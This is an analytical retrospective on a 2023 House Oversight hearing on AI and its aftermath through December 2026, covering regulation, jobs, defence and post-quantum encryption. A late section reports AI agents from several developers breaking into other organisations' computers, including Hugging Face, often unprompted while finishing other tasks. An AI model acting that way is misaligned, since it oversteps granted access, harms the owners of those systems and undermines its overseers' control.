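Mfume said the hearing had "scared the hell out of me" and asked the witnesses what frightened them most about algorithms that make mistakes. Schmidt again named the loss of time to think. He added that even with enough time, someone would have to decide whether the person or the system had the final say. He expected the armed forces to use AI mainly for sensing and analysis in the near term, as in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses it to examine drone footage. Service members spent long hours watching screens, he said, and a computer could alert them when a tank moved. He said AI was certainly not ready to make a final life-or-death decision and might never be.

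That limit is hard to reconcile with the rest of what Schmidt said. He wanted the United States to stay ahead of China in military AI, and he complained that the government was slow to adopt it. But competition between the two countries would push each to take people out of the decision, so his approach could make the outcome he feared most more likely. Falling behind is dangerous too, and a country with weak defenses might panic sooner. Still, nobody at the hearing raised the obvious alternative, an agreement with China to keep people in charge of such decisions.

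### When to regulate, and whether to copy Europe

MeriTalk reported that the witnesses "unanimously agreed" that AI needed guardrails before it was widely deployed. But Schmidt told Mace nearly the opposite: let American companies and scientists invent the technology, and then "you guys can work on the edges where you have misuse". That advice is also hard to reconcile with his written statement, which said that decisions about AI should involve experts from many disciplines, "not just technologists".

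Connolly doubted that Congress would do even that much. He said it had been very reluctant to regulate social media and had left Silicon Valley entrepreneurs to become billionaires and make huge decisions about what people could post. He asked Mądry why AI should be any different.

Mądry called regulation a very important tool but did not want Congress to rush it. He said AI was moving so fast that even hurried rules might come too late. He wanted the government to start by asking companies what objectives their algorithms had, why they chose those objectives, how anyone would know whether the algorithms met them, and how the public could have a say. Connolly said he "wouldn't bet the farm" on rapid federal rules. Mądry answered, "That's exactly what I'm worried about," and asked for the conversations to start now.

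Mądry's questions were well chosen, because a company knows a system's goals even when nobody can explain the system's answers. The plan's weakness is that a company can answer politely and change nothing. Mądry did not say what should happen after a bad answer, or how long to keep asking questions before making rules. If AI is moving too fast for hurried regulation to work, a long inquiry would not keep up either.

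The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), which the Republican majority issued the day after the hearing, said Republicans had asked how to set guardrails without stifling innovation. Mace was the only Republican who asked a witness that question.

At the end, Khanna, whose district is in Silicon Valley, asked how Europe and the United States compared, saying it drove him "crazy" when Europeans lectured Americans about technology. Schmidt gave what he called a cynical answer, that Europe would lead in regulation and "therefore, not lead in anything else". Mądry said that Silicon Valley was doing great but that the country should not leave such an important technology to it.

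Schmidt gave too little support for his claim that regulation holds Europe back in technology. Europe had fewer large technology companies than the United States long before it began drafting its AI Act, and there are other possible causes, such as less investment. Hickok's written statement also contained a counterexample. China, the rival Schmidt feared most, was pursuing "an aggressive regulatory strategy" alongside its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its rules served different purposes from Europe's, including political control, but they show that a country can regulate heavily and still compete. Hickok expected Europe, as the first to act, to set rules that the global industry would follow.

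Connolly returned to the subject in his closing remarks. Schmidt might be right about the Europeans, he said, but Congress could still learn from them, "either things not to do or things to do". Ten weeks later, senators showed considerable interest in European-style rules, according to *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute found a very different mood in the Senate by May 2025.

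### Jobs

Timmons said competing businesses would inevitably try to cut costs by replacing workers with technology, and asked Crowder how the country would manage. Crowder said he didn't know if he had "a perfect answer". He hoped companies would automate the less valuable tasks and free employees for better ones. That describes what a good employer might do, but it doesn't address the pressure to cut costs that Timmons had raised.

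Schmidt was more confident. He said he had heard for 20 years that technology would destroy jobs, yet the country now had a huge shortage of workers. The biggest gap, he said, was in truck driving, the job that automation was supposed to eliminate. He also said that people who used a computer at work earned more, and he expected AI, as a "digital partner", to have the same effect. Timmons had asked which jobs AI would create and which it would threaten, but Schmidt did not name any in either group.

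Greene brought up recent layoffs at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Microsoft. Alphabet had announced 12,000 job cuts while its chief executive singled out AI as a key area for investment. Microsoft had announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI days after saying it would lay off 10,000 people. Greene also worried about AI's effect on software engineers, journalists and graphic designers, and about AI replacing teachers. Schmidt suggested she tell her constituents that AI would make people more successful and raise their incomes, at least for the next 20 years.

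The evidence on both sides was thin. Greene's examples show companies cutting staff while investing in AI, but not that AI did the work of anyone who lost a job. The truck drivers Schmidt cited were still in demand partly because self-driving trucks were rare, so their case is weak evidence of what would happen once those trucks were common. Computer users may earn more partly because well-paid jobs tend to involve computers. Schmidt also reasoned from the previous 20 years, although he had opened his testimony by saying that AI divided history into a before and an after, which, if true, would make the past a poor guide to the job market.

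### Face recognition and errors that spread

Gomez recalled a test of face-recognition software on members of Congress soon after his election. He probably meant a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union. The software wrongly matched about 28 members with people who had committed crimes, even though the photographs were well-lit portraits from the members' own websites. A blurred image from a street camera would give such software much less detail. Gomez said these errors disproportionately affect women and people of color. He and Mark Meadows, a conservative Republican who had served on the committee, had agreed that this was a problem but had not found a solution.

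He asked Hickok what Congress could do. She feared that systems in different parts of life would become connected, so that "one erroneous decision from one system" would become the input to another. Suppose a false match leads to a man's arrest. A landlord's screening software finds the arrest and rejects his application for an apartment. A lender's software then marks him down because he has no stable address. Each program may work as intended, but the man has lost an apartment and his credit because of one bad match, which the lender may never learn about. Hickok's problem could arise even among products that share only the data they pass along, whereas in Mądry's AI supply chain, many products share a flaw in the model beneath them.

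She wanted systems that affect people's rights to be transparent and their decisions to be replicable, meaning that someone else could enter the same information and get the same result. Otherwise, someone refused a job or insurance can't trace the decision or hold anyone liable. Five minutes was too short to turn these principles into a bill. Gomez asked whether it was too late for guardrails. Hickok said it was not, because lawmakers and the people who use these systems still "hold the power".

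Privacy got even less attention. Burchett asked Mądry about the risks to personal privacy, but Mądry didn't hear him properly, and Burchett repeated the question without the word "privacy". Mądry talked first about unreliable answers, then added that systems which take in people's data could come to "know us better than we do".

### Technical staff for the government

Lynch asked Schmidt to grade the country's progress since the NSCAI report of 2021. Schmidt declined but estimated that Congress had adopted about half of the commission's recommendations, many through the annual defense bill. The commission had helped by writing the legislation itself. Schmidt thought the largest omission was a civilian academy that would train people in digital skills in return for a period of government service. Lynch, who had founded a charter school for science and technology, thought training should start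 much earlier. Hickok added that the government also needed lawyers, sociologists and ethicists who understood AI.

Khanna asked why the Pentagon, whose research had led to the internet, now found it so hard to adopt new technology. Schmidt blamed a purchasing system built around 15-year cycles, even though software needs constant revision. He also called it "stupid" that the military assigned brilliant technical graduates to guard duty.

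Mądry said that bureaucracy had left the Defense Department "completely crippled" in adopting AI. He knew the problem from helping to run an AI course for generals and other national security leaders, half of which dealt with management. He also said that DARPA should do more on generative language models. Mądry's *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2023), submitted before the hearing, lists about $4.8 million in related research grants from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The grants gave him firsthand knowledge of military research and an interest in seeing it grow.

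### Closing remarks and written questions

Mace closed by promising more hearings. "I don't think that we are ready," she said of what was about to happen. She predicted that within five years, if it wasn't happening already, "AI will be programming AI, and then what's next?" Her last question suggests she meant that AI would do much of the work of designing and improving its successors. Progress might then depend less on how fast people could work. In a weaker sense, the prediction was nearly true when she made it, because programmers were already using AI tools to write code in 2023.

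Connolly said he found the conversation intriguing but wanted more. He thought the country needed "guidelines and guideposts" early, before the technology had advanced too far for Congress to anticipate its problems. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, Hickok's organization, quoted both closing statements as signs that members "appeared to share her assessment". Mace and Connolly did agree with Hickok that the country was unprepared, but Mace did not endorse the legislation she wanted, and Connolly named no bill.

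Members had five legislative days to send further written questions. Connolly sent some to all four witnesses, and Mace sent some to everyone except Hickok. The published transcript lists these questions but does not include their text or any answers.

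## What happened afterwards, March 2023 to December 2026

Mace kept her promise to hold more hearings on AI. Over the next three and a half years, the subcommittee examined the government's own use of AI, then Biden's executive power, then competition with foreign rivals, and finally AI systems that had broken into other people's computers.

### The subcommittee's later hearings

The subcommittee's second AI hearing, on September 14, 2023, asked how federal agencies were using the technology. In the transcript, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (House Oversight Committee, 2024), Mace calls AI "just a tool" that people can easily abuse "without the proper guardrails". She wanted limits on the government to guard against biased decisions and intrusions on privacy, and complained that most of the policy debate was about policing private companies. She also cited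 a study that found AI would probably affect 130,000 federal jobs, including those of 20,000 tax examiners and agents, and questioned whether the IRS needed to hire more people. Connolly said that every member of Congress was now interested in AI, but he was less sure "how much Members of Congress know about it".

The subcommittee held hearings on deepfakes in November 2023 and March 2024. It also held two on the White House's AI policy, titled "White House Policy on AI" in December 2023 and "White House Overreach on AI" in March 2024. In October 2023, Biden had signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

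Shontel Brown of Ohio became the subcommittee's ranking member in January 2025, when Connolly moved up to the same post on the full committee. Connolly died in May. In June, the subcommittee held a hearing on quantum computing, with Crowder as a witness again, and in September it returned to AI in general. In her opening statement, in the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), Mace compared AI to the contests over space and nuclear technology and said the United States was "now in a race for leadership in AI". She said the country would shape the standards and the ethics if it led, and would otherwise give that influence to "adversaries who do not share our values". Schmidt had told her something similar in 2023.

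Mace still wanted companies to develop AI responsibly and deploy it safely. In September 2023 she had worried mostly about what the government might do to its citizens, but two years later her main worry was losing. The text ChatGPT wrote for her in March 2023 had called for a legal framework to hold companies accountable, and neither of these later opening statements repeated that call.

The argument about regulation had changed too. At the first hearing, members had worried about whether Congress would act too soon or too late. Now Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, asked Congress to pause enforcement of state and local AI laws for ten years while it decided what to do. She said state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025 alone, and that a small company could not keep up with them. The Senate had rejected a similar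 pause 99 to 1 two months earlier.

### AI agents that hacked

On December 2, 2026, Mace's subcommittee and another Oversight panel held a joint hearing in response to "AI-enabled cyber incidents" (House Oversight Committee, *Defend, Detect, Disclose*, 2026). Over the previous six months, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others had carried out a series of hacks. In the best-known case, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI software. In *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, Johnson (2026) reports that the committee disagreed about whether the hacks called for new law.

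Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies that left gaps in their own systems could not excuse themselves by calling their models "too strong or unpredictable to control". Democrats promised investigations and new rules after they won the November elections. Burlison, who in 2023 had joked about welcoming his future overlords, wanted to know where existing laws fell short before Congress wrote new ones. He named the laws against fraud and theft, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

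That last example shows a gap in the hacking law, which, as Johnson points out, makes people criminally liable only if they specifically intended to enter a computer without permission. In many of the reported cases, nobody asked the AI agent to break in anywhere, and it did so to finish some other task. This is a version of Mądry's 2023 question about who is liable when everyone involved has taken due care.

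Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favors light regulation, answered that people were still responsible because they had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and set the goals. He said the law could require them to do so with reasonable care. He wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, to use its existing powers. Chilson's argument helps victims of a careless company more than victims of one that took every precaution then known, which was the case that worried Mądry.

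Burlison also asked, "How effective is a regulation that takes 2-3 years to develop" when the technology will have changed by the time it takes effect? The question is fair, and Mądry had raised it himself. But at that pace, a rule begun after the March 2023 hearing would have been in force by the time Burlison spoke. Rules written for the chatbots of 2023 might have missed hacking agents, though a duty to test models and report serious incidents would have covered both.

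White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Mace suggested private organizations might have to lead security work. The main AI developers had already agreed with Trump on nonbinding safety commitments that include outside evaluation of their models. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger AI rules, asked Congress to require testing, incident reports and outside evaluation.

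### Still no general AI law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed narrow laws on AI but no general one. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, for example, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and required websites to remove them on request. Hickok had told the subcommittee about harassers using such images, but other campaigners had pressed for a law for years, and nothing suggests that her testimony led to it.

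The FRONTIER Act is the closest thing to a general AI law. It came out of a broader draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July 2026, Obernolte introduced the parts on the most advanced models as a separate bill, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

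The bill would place the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists them: published descriptions of each model, plans for managing risk, independent audits, reports of serious incidents and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. A company can meet these requirements without explaining how its model reaches each answer, so they avoid the difficulty with Schmidt's 2023 proposal that AI systems should "publish how their algorithms work". They also apply to the few companies that make base models, which is where Mądry thought regulators should look. They do little for someone who lost a job or a loan because of a biased system, which was Hickok's main concern.

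House committees approved 11 AI bills during the summer of 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of them had reached a full House vote by September 17. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in early December, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. In November, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a competing bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and follow safety plans or face civil penalties.

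### Two requests that members could check

Hickok had asked for OMB's overdue rules on how agencies use AI. Six months later OMB still hadn't published them, and Mace told the September 2023 hearing that it was "more than 2 years behind schedule". OMB published a draft for public comment that November and the final guidance in March 2024. The final guidance required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer. By December 2024, agencies also had to test any AI that affected people's safety or rights, monitor its performance, and stop using it if it failed to meet the standards.

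About a year after the hearing, OMB issued the guidance Hickok had asked for. Both the 2020 law and Biden's executive order required it, however, so OMB might have issued it on the same day without her testimony. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with a version meant to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. The new version kept the chief AI officers and still requires testing for uses it labels "high-impact."

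Crowder's request to renew the National Quantum Initiative was less successful. He repeated it in June 2025 at the House Oversight Committee hearing *Preparing for the Quantum Age* (2025), but Congress still had not renewed the program when senators introduced their bill in January 2026. Federal quantum research continued, because Congress can fund a program whose authorization has expired, but the agencies had no up-to-date plan or spending targets from Congress. Brenda Rubenstein, a chemist at Brown University, was more worried about the research budget. She told the June hearing that the administration's proposed cuts would eliminate 85 percent of the National Science Foundation's physics funding.

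### The witnesses

On March 30, 2023, three weeks after Hickok testified, her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and halt new commercial releases of its GPT models. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT, six days after the hearing. The complaint called GPT-4 biased, deceptive and a risk to privacy and public safety. Although Hickok had told Congress that the country lacked the laws it needed, the complaint relied on the FTC's long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2026, Chilson recommended using the same power.

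The FTC did not halt the releases. In July 2023, news organizations reported that it had opened an investigation into OpenAI and was asking about data security and false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The complaint had raised some of the same issues, but that doesn't establish that it led to the investigation.

Mądry joined OpenAI later in 2023. In October the company announced that he would lead its new Preparedness team, which was to study catastrophic risks from advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and systems that copy themselves without permission. He had told Mace in March that he was more worried about something "more mundane". He had also warned that a few upstream companies would gain a great deal of power, and OpenAI was the most prominent of them. Schmidt had told members that university researchers had no access to the largest models,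 which was a practical argument for the move. OpenAI moved Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024.

In 2023, Schmidt had been concerned about shortages of skilled people and chips. When he testified about competition again on April 9, 2025, he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the country might not have enough electricity. He thought data centers would probably need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

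He became less confident in the American lead over China. In November 2024 he told a Harvard audience that he had thought the United States was a couple of years ahead, but that China had caught up in the previous six months, despite the chip restrictions he had praised to Mace. In March 2025 he and two co-authors published a paper on AI and national security. *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that an American Manhattan Project for superhuman AI would provoke China into sabotage or worse. He had told Burchett in 2023 that such a project could not stay secret. In August 2025 he and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too preoccupied with superhuman AI, while China was putting ordinary AI to use in factories, apps and robots.

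### AI programming AI

Mace predicted in March 2023 that "AI will be programming AI" within five years, if not sooner. Her prediction came true more than a year before the five years were up. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, including software for building and testing new models.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, had described the trend to her subcommittee in September 2025. He cited measurements by METR, a research organization that times skilled people on tasks that AI can complete. OpenAI's GPT-5 could do software tasks that took an engineer two hours and 17 minutes, and that length was doubling every four to seven months. Hammond expected it to reach a full working day after two more doublings, within eight to 14 months. Models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so his forecast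 held up too.

Mace had followed her prediction by asking "and then what's next?", and that question is still open. People at the companies still do part of the research and decide what to build. Hammond thought that even if AI took over all of the research, shortages of computing power, data and energy might hold it back. According to Johnson, the SAFE AI Act outline would require companies to disclose how much of their research and development runs without people. That would at least let outsiders follow the change.

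### Jobs and wages

Schmidt predicted that "in the next 20 years or so" there would be "not enough people to fill these jobs". He also told Timmons that working with a computer raises pay, and that "on average, jobs go up" as the technology spreads. The 20-year period runs until about 2043, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

When Schmidt spoke, the United States had about 1.6 job openings for every unemployed person, and he offered this shortage of workers as evidence that technology does not destroy jobs. That evidence is now weaker, because by July 2025 government figures showed slightly fewer openings than unemployed people, for the first time since 2021. Higher interest rates probably explain much of the change, and a short downturn would not disprove a 20-year forecast.

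Research on particular occupations is more worrying for Schmidt. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford studied payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown, and pay had changed little. This is a bad early sign for Schmidt's forecast about jobs, but it provides little evidence about wages. It also fits Greene's worry about software engineers better than it fits Schmidt's advice to her.

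### China by 2030

Schmidt told members that China had announced it was "going to be the dominant force in AI in 2030". Three years before that date, China is close behind the United States but not dominant. The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months.

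Those few months matter less if the question is whose technology people use. Schmidt feared a world learning and working with tools "imbued with Chinese values". A free model that is slightly worse may spread further than a better one that users have to rent from an American company, so China could gain a great deal of influence without ever building the best model. The fear was reasonable, but the forecast has not come true so far, and Chinese dominance by 2030 looks unlikely if that means clearly surpassing the Americans.

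### Crowder's quantum computers

Crowder predicted that in "the middle of this decade" IBM would have "4,000 qubit systems" and would "demonstrate the first practical use of quantum computing". The first prediction was wrong. IBM announced a chip with 1,121 qubits in December 2023 and then concentrated on smaller chips that make fewer errors. In June 2025, Crowder told the subcommittee about a fleet of machines with "100-plus" qubits each, fewer than the 400 he had reported in 2023.

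This was more a change of method than a failure. Crowder said the smaller machines could run programs too complex for the largest ordinary supercomputers.

He also missed the date for practical use. In June 2025 he said that by 2026 IBM would show a "quantum advantage", meaning a result that beats every known ordinary method. That would be an important result, but easier to achieve than the fraud detection and aircraft materials he had described in 2023, because the problem solved need not be useful to any business. He expected a much more reliable machine by 2029.

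Denis Mandich, of the security company Qrypt, told the same hearing that breaking today's encryption would take roughly 4,000 logical qubits. A logical qubit is a group of physical qubits that correct each other's errors, so Mandich's figure is not comparable to the 4,000 qubits Crowder had promised. American Banker's *Lawmakers issue dire warnings about quantum data threats* reported that the best machines had reached 24 logical qubits and that IBM was aiming for 200 by 2029.

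### The new encryption

Agencies are supposed to replace their encryption before a quantum computer can break it. Crowder reassured Burchett in 2023 that researchers already had algorithms that "quantum computers are not good at solving". By June 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had approved three post-quantum standards. An official from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said agencies were still in the "very early stages" of switching under the law that Mace, Connolly and Khanna had passed.

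On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results that one of its internal Claude models had found about this new encryption. Two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a point slightly off the grid is extremely hard without secret information about the grid's layout. The NIST standards use "structured" lattices, which have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys shorter but that an attacker could exploit.

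Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit it. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), cryptographers had believed that the computation needed for an attack rises roughly exponentially with n, the size of each structured part of the lattice. With the number of parts fixed, the computation needed for the new attack rises roughly as n to the power of log n, which is much slower. Leaving out constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 means an increase from 2^256 to 2^512 under exponential growth, but only from 2^64 to 2^81 at the new rate.

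Those figures show how fast the number of operations grows, but they leave out enormous constants. An attack on even the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. The older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. NIST's standards also keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding more parts, so the slower growth in n doesn't directly weaken them. Anthropic reported no better attack using ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the repeating pattern.

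The Cryptography Incident Review Group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether improvements will make it practical. The group advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and design systems that let them replace a broken method quickly. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it "remains confident" in its standards and told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch. It also wanted cryptographers to revisit their projections in light of what AI can now do.

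Crowder's assurance has therefore held up, but with less certainty than he conveyed. The more immediate threat to encryption may come from AI, a possibility he did not mention. On December 2, three US security offices said AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Everyone who discussed encryption at the 2023 hearing had assumed that quantum computers would break it. Mandich came closer in 2025, when he told Mace that AI would be "incredibly useful" for breaking it.
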